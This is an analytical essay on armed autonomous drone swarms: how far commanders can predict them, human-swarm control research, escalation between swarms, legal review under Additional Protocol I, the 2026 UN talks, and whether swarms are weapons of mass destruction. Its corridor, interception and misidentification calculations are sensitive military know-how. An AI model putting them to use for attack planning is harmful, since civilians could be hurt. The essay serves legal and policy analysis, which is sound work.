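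The swarm has to choose each corridor with equal probability. If it takes one of the eight corridors 30% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, an enemy who guards that corridor and one other intercepts it 40% of the time, compared with 25% if the chances are equal. Even with equal chances, random choice gives limited protection over many missions, because the chance of at least one interception in ten crossings is 94%.

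The commander doesn't know which corridor the swarm will take either, but knows that it will stay within the eight, arrive between 2:00 and 2:40, and attack only the radar site at the far end. These facts hold for every corridor, so the commander can judge the mission before launch. However, all eight corridors have to be acceptable. If two of them pass over villages and the commander rules them out, the enemy can ignore them too, and the chance of interception rises to 33%. With only four acceptable corridors it would be 50%. Ruling out corridors therefore makes interception more likely, but the commander can calculate by how much.

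The drones could also choose their corridors separately. If 80 drones each pick one at random and the guards stop every drone that comes their way, the guards stop 20 on average, and between 12 and 28 in about 95% of missions. A swarm that crosses together loses either no drones or all 80. Separate choices therefore make the number of drones that arrive more predictable, but the drones can't support one another on the way, and the commander has to accept drones in every corridor at once.

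When the US Air Force began testing a swarm of 103 Perdix microdrones, planners asked for a flight plan for each one, according to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The drones work out their own paths in flight, so the planners had to move from "you need a flight plan" to "you need a box". Military planners were already used to boxes because crewed aircraft sometimes search for targets within an assigned area.

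### Where the separation breaks down

The 25% figure holds only if the enemy can't react in time. If each guard post can see the swarm coming and reach the corridors on either side, two posts can cover six of the eight corridors, and the chance of interception rises to 75%.

A swarm that reacts to the enemy can do even worse. Suppose it avoids any corridor where it detects a radar signal and picks at random from the rest. An enemy who knows this can put cheap transmitters in six corridors and its launchers in the other two, and intercept the swarm every time. The enemy can also change the consequences of an attack without changing the swarm's path. If it parks a permitted target beside a hospital after launch, the likely harm is greater than the commander expected, even though the area, the time and the type of target are unchanged.

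Letting the members choose targets causes a different problem. Suppose a swarm with six warheads finds 20 vehicles of a permitted type. It could attack any of 38,760 sets of six. This doesn't matter if the commander would accept an attack on any of the 20. But if one of them is next to a school and the swarm chooses at random, there is a 30% chance it will attack that one. The commander can foresee that a random choice will be acceptable only if every option is acceptable, and the commander may not know all the options.

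The swarm may also misidentify what it finds. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) says that poor, scarce or biased data may lead to unpredictable and harmful outcomes. UNIDIR's catalogue *Publications on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Military Artificial Intelligence* (2021) summarises a study that calls such failures "known unknowns", because they are bound to happen but nobody can anticipate them individually. A list of permitted targets is therefore a much weaker limit than a geofence.

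Lost communication makes all of this worse. War on the Rocks' *Commanding the Swarm* points out that swarm members without a direct link can still coordinate by watching one another, as flocking animals do, or by altering their surroundings, as termites do. The swarm may keep working while its commander knows less and less about it. At 15 metres per second, a drone that has been silent for ten minutes could be anywhere within 9 kilometres of its last reported position, an area of about 250 square kilometres. Confining it to a box of 2 by 2 kilometres reduces that to 4 square kilometres, if the drone can reliably tell where it is. But the commander still can't call off the attack if civilians enter the box.

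A designer could program the swarm to return home when it loses contact. This makes its behaviour more predictable to the commander, but an enemy with a jammer can then send the swarm home, and perhaps ambush it on the way.

### What a commander needs to know

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare ways of organising a swarm by their resilience, predictability, speed, technical sophistication and openness to human influence. They find that no design is best on all five. A swarm with one member controlling the rest is more predictable, because a human gives it more detailed orders, but it is vulnerable to an enemy destroying that member if no other can take over. A swarm that receives only a goal and assigns its own roles is more resilient and less predictable. They suggest that resilience and speed may matter most in a mass attack on air defences, while predictability may matter more than speed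 in an attack on soft targets.

A library of pre-programmed behaviours partly avoids this trade-off. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare it to the standard procedures that soldiers follow. The commander can't foresee the situation but knows roughly how the swarm will respond, provided the library covers that situation.

These rankings are qualitative judgements based on published work, 21 interviews and a focus group of 15 experts. They also treat predictability as a single attribute, defined as how well an operator can foresee the way a swarm will interpret and carry out a task. The swarm with eight corridors might score badly on this measure, even though its commander knows everything needed to approve the mission.

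In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study of military AI in general, Holland Michel (2020) asks what "predictable" and "understandable" mean, how much of each quality a particular use requires, and how to assure that level. According to the summary *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, the study's recommendations include agreeing on common terms, studying what determines the appropriate level, and developing standard metrics for grading both. A swarm would need separate grades for its paths, overall distribution, limits and consequences.

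A user can understand a system without being able to predict it. Anyone can understand the alpha algorithm in a minute, for example, and still fail to foresee that the swarm will split. The disarmament group Article 36 rightly argues that users are less able to predict a system they don't understand well enough, but the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) is more useful here because it defines transparency for an operator as both understandability and predictability. A commander therefore needs to see how the swarm behaved in tests as well as how its rules work.

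*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) lists what an operator has to know in a search task, including the positions of the robots and the target, how many robots are near the target, their speed and direction, and the time left. Much of this concerns the group, so the operator doesn't have to foresee every path. The commander of an armed swarm would also need to know who else is in the area and how old that information is. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about swarms in civilian emergencies, argues that meaningful control depends on what operators can see, how the system shows uncertainty, whether they can override it, and how their organisation judges their decisions, as well as on having a human in the loop.

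### Can people forecast what a swarm will do?

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which an operator could command eight to twelve robots at once. With more robots than that, operators have to command groups, so they need some idea of how a group will respond.

The timing of a command matters because a swarm takes time to settle after each one. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for cases where an operator does better by leaving the swarm alone for a while. In the experiment, people directed a swarm to find targets. Communication delays made the swarm harder to control, but a predictive display helped to remove this effect. There was also evidence of neglect benevolence, which operators exploited through two equally successful strategies.

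A simple example shows how a later command can work better. Suppose the spacing s between robots moves towards the last commanded spacing c at the rate

ds/dt = −0.1(s − c)

The robots are 20 metres apart and closing towards a commanded spacing of 2 metres when the operator decides that 8 metres would be better:

| When the operator sends the new command | When the spacing settles within 0.5 m of 8 m |
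|---|---|
| Immediately | After 32 s |
| After 11 s | After 11 s |
| After 20 s | After 40 s |

The old command brings the robots together faster than the new one would, because its target spacing is much smaller. After 11 seconds they happen to be 8 metres apart, and the new command only has to keep them there. An operator who waits 20 seconds has to make them spread out again.

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that this effect exists for a class of linear systems and gives an algorithm for finding the best time to give input. It argues that software should help with the timing because people have a limited ability to judge it. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reports a later experiment in which people could learn to approximate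 the best timing. Displays of the swarm's consensus variables (the values its members were trying to agree on) could improve their performance.

If a swarm is doing something dangerous, such as heading for a crowd, the operator should not wait for the formation to settle before sending a stop command. A designer could give emergency commands priority and test them while the formation is unsettled, since that is when an operator is most likely to need them.

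Operators may also find it easier to command the shape of the whole group. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people herded a swarm using a robot, which they either steered directly or controlled by choosing set manoeuvres defined relative to the swarm's outline. Participants reported a lower workload with the set manoeuvres but suggested adding a way to override them, which the researchers think would help when a swarm splits or disperses unexpectedly.

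These experiments give some reason to think that people can learn how a swarm responds to commands. They provide little evidence about whether a commander can forecast the effects of an armed swarm on a battlefield, where the enemy may be jamming the data that the display relies on. Perhaps few researchers have been in a position to study both questions. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2019) found little interaction between the fields of swarm robotics and military swarms, although the two are closely related.

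### When two swarms meet

Each side can test its own swarm but not how it will interact with the enemy's, because neither will give the other its controller. Interaction between several systems or swarms could make them less predictable, according to the summary of a 2016 UN meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, cited by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli. *The more than human biopolitics of swarming* reports a concern that such interactions could also escalate a conflict.

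Suppose side A sends 1.5 drones for every enemy drone it detects near the border, and side B sends 0.8 for every one of A's. If B starts with 10 drones, A sends 15, B increases to 12, A increases to 18, and so on. Both forces grow by 20% each round. If a round takes 5 seconds, B has more than 100 drones in the air after about 65 seconds. If B sent only 0.6 drones for each of A's, both forces would shrink by 10% each round toward zero.

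Escalation depends on whether the product of the two ratios exceeds 1, and each side knows only its own ratio. Tests against a fixed number of intruders would show nothing wrong, because A would send its 15 drones and stop. Tests against many simulated opponents would reveal the danger, but not how the real opponent is programmed. A can at least cap its own response at, say, 30 drones whatever B does, but B may have no cap.

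The usual analogy is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. US regulators concluded that a large automated sell order in an already volatile market had set off reactions from other firms' trading programs. Programs that had coped with ordinary trading made the fall worse when they all reacted at once. The analogy works on this point because testing each program separately would not have shown what they would do together.

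The comparison with financial markets is too reassuring in other ways. The futures exchange halted trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades. Opposing armies have no equivalent body that can pause both of them, and nobody can undo an attack. Trading firms could also test their programs on years of shared market data, while two swarms may meet for the first time in a crisis.

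The analogy can also exaggerate the danger. Trading programs can exchange thousands of orders in a second, whereas drones have to fly to each other and eventually run out of power and warheads. People may therefore have time to intervene, but not necessarily enough. In the example, a commander who needed two minutes to work out what was happening would be about a minute too late to keep B's force below 100.

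## Reviewing a swarm weapon under the law of targeting

The main text of the law of targeting is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The law requires certain people, at certain moments, to judge what an attack is likely to do to civilians, but it doesn't require anyone to predict which drone will go where.

Suppose an army wants to buy a swarm of 50 drones with one warhead each. A commander gives the swarm an area of 3 by 3 kilometres, a limit of half an hour and a type of target, armoured vehicles. A drone that finds one broadcasts its position, and the nearest free drone attacks. If it misses, another takes over. The area contains a village and a road that civilians use. A legal reviewer would have to work through these rules:

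| Rule | Who has to foresee something | What they have to foresee | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon review (Article 36) | The state, before it adopts the weapon | Whether the expected use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | Tests of the whole swarm at its intended size, with lost messages and an opponent |
| Indiscriminate attacks (Article 51(4)) | Whoever plans or orders the attack | That the weapon can be aimed at a military target and its effects limited | Enforced limits on area, time and warheads, and rates of mistaken identification |
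| Proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) | The same people, at launch | Civilian harm and military advantage | The range of outcomes over many simulated missions, checked against real trials |
| Precautions (Article 57) | Planners before launch, and whoever can still intervene afterwards | Whether targets are lawful, whether another method would do less harm, and whether anything has changed | Comparisons with other weapons, and timed trials of the abort command |

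### Which states the rules bind

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States, India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey are not, but they are still bound by customary law, which applies to states whatever treaties they have joined. Most lawyers accept that customary law includes rules on indiscriminate attacks, proportionality and precautions.

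It is less certain whether customary law also requires weapon reviews. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic transcripts of talks on autonomous weapons, Ukraine observes that some states outside the Protocol have effective reviews, while some parties to it have no procedure. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their conclusions, so outsiders can rarely check them.

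### Fifty approved drones are not an approved swarm

Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state has to consider the use it expects, not every possible misuse. It can approve a weapon with conditions, such as allowing attacks on ships at sea but not on vehicles in a town.

Suppose an army's lawyers approved a drone two years ago, when one person steered each machine. A software update now lets 50 of them find and share targets. Each drone still passes its old tests, but the group has a new way of choosing what to hit. This is arguably a new method of warfare, so the reviewer should examine the swarm as a whole. In a 2019 SIPRI study of human control over military swarms, Maaike Verbruggen likewise treats controlling a swarm as a different problem from controlling a single machine.

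States disagree about how big a change to a weapon must be to require a new review. At the talks, Russia wanted to delete a paragraph on modifications because it thought the ordinary review duty already covered them. The United States, according to a United Nations transcript, proposed reviewing changes that could make a weapon unlawful in all circumstances or substantially alter when it may lawfully be used. The United Kingdom preferred to review changes that have a "material impact" on how the weapon finds and attacks targets, or on its expected effects.

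Even a small change to a swarm can matter. Two of Jung and colleagues' repairs, for example, each worked alone but not in combination. Going from 20 drones to 50 can also change how the group behaves, even though it may require no new code. A sensible approval would therefore name a software version and a range of swarm sizes, and require new evidence for anything else.

### Whether the swarm's effects can be limited

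Article 51(4) forbids attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military target, or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. No matter how its drones coordinate, the swarm in the example can make at most 50 strikes, all within 9 square kilometres and 30 minutes.

But the limit on area is only as reliable as the drones' positioning, so the reviewer should ask for a trial in which testers send the drones false satellite signals.

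The limits also do nothing to separate tanks from tractors, since 50 strikes on houses in the village would satisfy all three. The swarm has to identify its targets, and sharing them changes how often it gets this wrong. Suppose 200 civilian vehicles pass through the area during the mission, and a drone that looks at one has a 0.5% chance of mistaking it for an armoured vehicle. If one drone looked at each vehicle once, there would be one mistaken target per mission on average. If ten drones see each vehicle, the average depends on how their errors are related:

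| Drones' errors | Any one drone can name a target | A second drone has to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.8 mistaken targets | 0.05 |
| Identical | 1 | 1 |

Confirmation helps only if the errors differ, as with neighbours voting on whether a robot is faulty. A real swarm would fall somewhere between the two rows, because its members run the same software but see a vehicle from different angles. Testing a single drone can't show where the swarm falls, so the reviewer needs tests in which several drones look at the same vehicles.

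### One attack or fifty

Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The assessment can depend on whether each strike or the whole mission counts as one attack. The Protocol's definition of attacks, "acts of violence against the adversary", could describe either.

Suppose the swarm destroys 50 vehicles. Forty are in open fields with nobody nearby, and ten are beside houses, where each strike is likely to kill two civilians. A commander who assesses the mission as one attack weighs 20 likely civilian deaths against 50 destroyed vehicles, and might accept that. If each strike is assessed as a separate attack, the same commander might refuse the ten beside houses, because each is likely to kill two civilians to destroy one vehicle.

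Several states, including the United Kingdom, declared when they ratified the Protocol that they would assess military advantage from an attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. These declarations support using the total, but they don't settle where one attack ends and the next begins. The Protocol also forbids bombardment that treats several clearly separate targets in a town or village, such as three tanks in different streets, as a single target.

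Only people can owe these legal duties. In the example, the last human decision is the launch, so the commander has to judge every strike the swarm might make before launching it. It seems best to apply the test twice, to the mission as a whole and to each kind of strike within it. Otherwise, someone could use forty harmless strikes to excuse ten that would be unlawful on their own. Some states would probably consider applying it twice stricter than the law requires.

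How the commander describes the targets also matters. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, the chair of the talks distinguished a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets from which the system chooses. If scouts have found a column of 12 tanks and the commander sends the swarm against it, the drones only divide the tanks among themselves. If the order is to attack any armoured vehicle in the area, the drones choose the targets, and the commander knows much less about who will be near those targets.

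### Estimating the harm

In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. Under this test, "may be expected" doesn't mean a mathematical average, and a commander who ignores a test report can't use not having read it as an excuse.

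Suppose one swarm kills one civilian on every mission, while another kills 100 civilians on one mission in 100 and none on the rest. Both kill one civilian per mission on average, so a commander who receives only that figure can't tell them apart.

Even if testing reveals the 1% chance of a massacre, lawyers may disagree about whether the attack "may be expected" to cause that harm, because the law sets no minimum probability. But it would be odd to ignore the risk, since an army that flew 200 such missions would have an 87% chance of at least one massacre.

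Tests of the swarm also provide only part of the estimate. The rest depends on who will be in the area, which has to be judged from intelligence and can change within minutes. If a commander wrongly believes a village is empty, the estimate will be wrong even if the swarm was well tested.

### Calling off the attack

Article 57 requires planners to do everything feasible to verify targets and to choose methods that reduce civilian harm. The reviewer should therefore compare the swarm with the alternatives. If having a person approve each target would take 40 seconds and let few vehicles escape, leaving that step out would be hard to justify.

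The same article requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm may be excessive. It doesn't specify to whom this must become apparent. Gunners can't recall a shell either, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while this swarm searches for targets for half an hour. Far more can change in that time, and there is more opportunity to notice the change.

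Suppose a line of buses enters the area and the commander orders the swarm to stop. If each drone independently has a 95% chance of receiving the order, the chance that all 50 receive it is only 8%, and on average 2.5 drones carry on. A safer design would give each drone permission to attack for one minute at a time and disarm it unless a new permission arrives. A lost message would then stop a drone instead of leaving it armed. However, an enemy could disarm the swarm by jamming it, so the army may resist this design.

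### When members re-task each other

The rule that another drone takes over after a miss can lead to extra strikes. Suppose four drones are free, and one announces that it will take the target. If each of the other three has a 20% chance of not receiving the announcement and attacking too, there is a 49% chance of at least one extra attack. An estimate of the damage to a nearby house that assumes one warhead would then be too low. The designer could give each drone its own time slot and let it attack only if its camera shows that the vehicle is still intact. This would work without messages, though smoke from the first strike might hide the vehicle.

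GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a diplomatic draft from December 2025, addressed part of this problem. It called for limits on the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously, and for measures to ensure that the weapon can't significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention. Under these terms, a weapon could probably swap one approved tank for another, but it could not add trucks to its list of targets on its own.

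A swarm that switches from a tank in a field to one beside a school might also comply with its mission parameters, so these should describe the surroundings as well as the targets, for example by forbidding strikes within 200 metres of specified buildings.

On these facts, a reviewer could reasonably approve the swarm for use against armoured vehicles in open country, but only in the tested version and swarm sizes, and with permissions that expire. Approval for the village would need a limit on warheads per target and evidence about shared identification errors. It would probably also need a person to approve each strike near houses.

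### How much predictability the law demands

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that predictability requirements in a draft UN text put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

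The ICRC also proposes rules that go beyond existing law. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and another would restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. As an example of a target the second rule would exclude, the ICRC gives a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The swarm considered here would comply with both rules because it attacks only armoured vehicles, but it could still fail the test of predictability.

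The United States objects that humanitarian law contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon. It said at the talks that it could accept some of the proposed terms if the text tied them to existing rules, such as distinction and proportionality. Russia said that predictability, traceability and explainability were still unclear and needed definitions. The United Kingdom noted that "predictable" has no distinct legal meaning.

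Those who think existing law is enough can also point out that every weapon, including an artillery shell, is predictable only statistically, and that courts have dealt with this. In its 2007 judgment against Milan Martić, the Yugoslavia tribunal considered rockets fired at Zagreb from close to their maximum range, where they could land up to about a kilometre off target. It found that the rockets could not hit specific targets in those circumstances. The judges could apply the existing rules to a measured scatter without a separate ban on unpredictable weapons.

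This is a good argument against demanding certainty. Turkey made a similar point when it asked for "adequately" before "predictable", arguing that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a complex system. Australia, France and Singapore also wanted a qualifier. But shells scatter around a point that somebody chose, and armies have measured the scatter over many firings. A swarm may choose its own targets, its members may all make the same mistake, and its error rate may change when an enemy interferes. Statistics are acceptable in principle, but they have to describe whole missions in conditions like those of the planned attack, and such statistics may not exist for a new swarm.

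In perhaps the best reply to the American objection, Pakistan argued that a person can judge an attack by its anticipated effects only if the weapon's behaviour can be anticipated. Even without a separate duty to understand the weapon, a commander who has no idea what it will do can't judge whether an attack is proportionate. The two sides would therefore agree about a completely unpredictable swarm, but would be more likely to disagree about one that had performed well in 500 desert trials for reasons nobody could explain. The American approach might allow its use in a similar desert, while the ICRC's could rule it out.

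### Responsibility for harm nobody foresaw

If the swarm passes its review and the commander takes every feasible precaution, but the swarm still kills 30 people at a market, the commander has probably committed no war crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person commits the crime of launching a disproportionate attack only if they know that the harm would be clearly excessive. The rules that hold commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes don't apply either, because a drone is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime.

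The state is easier to hold responsible, since it answers for everything its armed forces do and has to pay compensation for breaches of the Protocol. But if nobody could reasonably have expected the deaths, the attack may have been lawful, and the victims' families may have no claim. In *War Torts*, Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposed making states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when nobody was at fault. This would also give armies a financial reason to test their swarms thoroughly, but states have shown little interest in accepting such liability.

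Some unforeseen harm could have been predicted. A tester may have seen the swarm split and not reported it, or a reviewer may have approved a swarm of 50 drones on evidence from a swarm of ten. Such failures could put the state in breach of its legal obligations and expose individuals to discipline or prosecution under national law. Once someone has investigated an accident and passed on the findings, later commanders can no longer claim that the same failure was unforeseeable.

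Investigating a swarm is difficult because the harm may come from several members that each worked as designed. For example, one drone might misidentify a van, a second might confirm the mistake, and a third might attack, destroying its own records in the explosion. Investigators could reconstruct these events only if the surviving drones had kept copies of the others' messages, with synchronised times. An army could make this record-keeping a condition of buying the swarm.

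Turkey told the UN talks that it remains unsettled which individual is responsible, and on what factual basis, when a system attacks without human intervention. The chair replied that this was why the draft included terms such as traceability and predictability.

### American policy

The US Department of Defense has its own rules in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so it could permit the swarm in the example.

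The directive has more detailed requirements for evidence than Article 36 does. It requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask for further instructions. If the system changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

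This standard is reasonable for a swarm, especially the requirement to test against an adaptive opponent. But it is a policy rather than a treaty, so a later administration can change it. It also gives other states no way to check the results.

### What the UN talks have settled

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that most others support.

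A group of government experts adopted its report by consensus overnight on 4–5 September 2026. A draft that the ICRC supported in August had required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed all references to these qualities and narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law alone. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the adopted report as non-binding.

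The report dropped predictability but kept a weaker requirement. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a later preparatory meeting, the chair says the report still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, and that it also requires human judgement and control. Austria regretted that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

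The Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a new mandate for the experts. They will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and in 2028 they will recommend whether it should be binding. The states agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

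Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the ICRC called this a missed opportunity. The ICRC urged governments to act on a resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The General Assembly doesn't need consensus, so supporters of a treaty could negotiate one there, but the United States and Russia would be unlikely to join it. For now, anyone reviewing a swarm has to apply the existing rules, with whatever standard of predictability their own government interprets them to require.

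## Deciding whether armed autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction

The law of targeting applies to drone swarms of any size. Some writers argue that large armed swarms also count as weapons of mass destruction (WMD), like nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Whether they do depends heavily on the definition of WMD.

### Definitions that disagree

The best-known definition of a weapon of mass destruction comes from a United Nations commission in 1948. *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) quotes the version that the General Assembly repeated in 1977, which covers atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect". According to TIME's *ARMAMENTS*, an American adviser to the same commission proposed a test based purely on harm, which would cover anything that could destroy "on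 the scale of a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake".

American criminal law sets a far lower bar. The U.S. Code (2020) counts any "destructive device" as a WMD, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Q&A on the News* explains that this includes a bomb or a grenade. Prosecutors could therefore charge the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a WMD, although the two bombs killed only three people. But another American statute, *50 USC 2302*, covers only weapons that can kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people" through chemicals, disease or radiation.

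These definitions give different answers for drones carrying explosives:

| Definition | One drone with a grenade | A swarm that could kill 250 people | A swarm that could kill 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, 1948 | No | Disputed | Probably |
| The adviser's proposal | No | Probably not | Probably |
| US criminal law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 50 USC 2302 | No | No | No |

The UN formula is unclear about a swarm that kills 250 people, because the weapons it lists differ so much in how many people they kill. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed fewer than 20 people, while the bombing of Hiroshima killed at least 70,000 civilians.

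The American security analyst Zachary Kallenborn has made the fullest case for classifying some swarms as WMD. One review found 20 definitions of WMD in use within the US government alone, so instead of choosing one, Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, identifies three reasons people treat WMD as a separate category: how many people they kill, the moral objection to weapons that can't spare civilians, and their unusual ways of killing, such as disease or radiation. He argues that swarms can kill as many people as WMD and that some raise the same moral objection, but that none kill in such unusual ways unless they carry WMD themselves.

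He considers that enough, which is debatable. By his own account, radiological weapons don't easily cause mass casualties, so an unusual way of killing may be the only one of the three features that all traditional WMD share.

### Which swarms count

Kallenborn argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction. "Fully autonomous" means that the drones both move and select targets without a person directing them. His two main premises are that an armed swarm can be made large enough to pass any threshold for mass casualties, and that a swarm that chooses its own targets can't adequately tell civilians from combatants.

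This excludes a lot:

- unarmed swarms;
- swarms in which people choose the targets;
- automated guns that can't move, such as the South Korean turret on the border with North Korea;
- "drones en masse", which people coordinate or program in advance and which don't communicate with one another.

The last exclusion applies to Russia's raids with hundreds of Shahed drones, unless the drones turn out to coordinate with each other. It also applies to a 2018 attack on Russian bases in Syria, which Kallenborn uses as the nearest real example.

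Kallenborn's definition also needs a minimum size, because otherwise two drones with pistols could qualify. Kallenborn (2020), in *In Defense of ‘WMD’*, uses a rule of thumb of 1,000 drones, each with as much explosive as a hand grenade, and says that a less arbitrary threshold would need modelling. Viveros Álvarez uses a broader definition, in which a group of drones can be a swarm even if people control each one from the ground, and a swarm becomes a WMD once it is large enough to do comparable damage.

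There seems little reason to give communication between drones so much weight in deciding whether a swarm is a WMD, since a thousand autonomous drones that didn't communicate could also kill a great many people. Kallenborn accepts that his reasoning could make any autonomous weapon capable of mass casualties a WMD, which suggests that his argument depends mainly on autonomy and the number of drones.

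### Scale without operators

The AI researcher Stuart Russell said, in an interview that Kallenborn quotes, that autonomous weapons turn into WMD "because you can launch as many as you want". In 2017 he presented *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film about small drones that find and kill people on their own.

If every drone needs a pilot, an attack by 10,000 drones at once needs 10,000 pilots. The attacker has to recruit, train and pay them all, and any of them might refuse or warn somebody. A much smaller group could carry out the attack with drones that need no pilots.

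This is a good argument, but pilots are only one of the limits. Somebody still has to pay for, build, store and launch the drones. Armies can also fire missiles and Shahed drones at fixed coordinates already, without a pilot for each. Autonomy extends this to people and vehicles that move.

The evidence that swarms scale easily is also weaker than it looks. In a shorter version of his argument, written for West Point's Modern War Institute, Kallenborn cites Intel's light shows, which grew from 100 drones flying at once in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018. These shows don't demonstrate that thousands of drones can find targets and coordinate.

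### How many people would die

The harm premise becomes easier to test as a formula:

deaths = drones launched × share that arrive × deaths per arrival

With 1,000 drones, half of them arriving and half of those killing one person, the result is 250. Changing one factor at a time gives:

| Change from the base case | Deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| All the drones arrive | 500 |
| A quarter arrive | 125 |
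| 5% arrive | 25 |
| Each arrival kills two people on average | 1,000 |
| One arrival in ten kills one person | 50 |
| 10,000 drones launched | 2,500 |
| 100,000 drones launched | 25,000 |

Increasing the share that arrive can at most double the result, because that share can't exceed 100%. Deaths per arrival depend on the size of the explosive and how crowded the target is. Only the number launched has no upper limit, so the claim that a swarm can pass "any" threshold depends on that number.

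The claim also assumes that the other two factors stay constant as the swarm grows, and they may not. If a defence can stop 400 drones and no more, doubling a swarm from 500 to 1,000 raises the number that get through from 100 to 600. But people take cover once an attack begins, and several drones may go after the same person, so deaths per arriving drone would probably fall. A shared failure could also stop nearly all the drones, as the wind did in Melbourne.

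There isn't much evidence about how many drones would reach their targets. Russia said it stopped all 13 drones in the 2018 attack, but a group that claimed responsibility said it had destroyed a missile launcher. Kallenborn could confirm neither account. He also cites a model in which eight uncoordinated drones attacked an American destroyer and four hit it, though jamming could have reduced that number considerably. A more recent essay, *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, says that 75% of drones made today never reach their targets. Most of those drones have human pilots and face an army's defences, so the figure may be a poor guide to autonomous drones attacking a city. Kallenborn found no attack by a true swarm that could be used to estimate how many people each arriving drone would kill.

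At the base-case rates, it would take 280,000 drones to kill 70,000 people. The harm premise is therefore plausible for a comparison with a chemical attack, but much less so for one with an atomic bomb on a city. Kallenborn seems to agree, as the summary of his later talk at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, likens swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and potentially low-yield nuclear ones.

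### Whether the drones can spare civilians

Kallenborn's second premise is about whether software can identify legitimate targets. A drone would have to tell a rifle from a rake, perhaps through smoke, and then work out whether the person holding the rifle is a soldier, a farmer or a soldier too badly wounded to fight. The roboticist Noel Sharkey thought in 2012 that machines might be able to make limited distinctions of this kind, in narrow circumstances, within 50 years. Another roboticist, Ronald Arkin, argues that robots could eventually do better than people, partly because a robot has less need to shoot first to protect itself. Kallenborn replies that several of Arkin's points assume near-human judgement, which Kallenborn didn't expect machines to have soon.

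He calls these swarms "inherently" indiscriminate, but his argument supports only a weaker claim. He says that future technology may solve the problem, and that it is easier at sea, where warships look different from civilian ships and there are no trees to hide behind. So unlike nerve gas, a swarm could be a WMD over a town but arguably not over the ocean, and could stop being one after a software update. His judgement about the software dates from 2020, so anyone relying on it now would need tests of current systems.

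Better discrimination doesn't always make a swarm less dangerous, either. Kallenborn warns that a government could commit genocide using swarms that recognise members of an ethnic group. An attacker who wants to kill civilians at random doesn't need the drones to discriminate at all, and *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology* argues that this makes the attack technically easier than fighting an army. In both cases the problem is the user's intent, which the second premise doesn't cover.

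### Objections to the label

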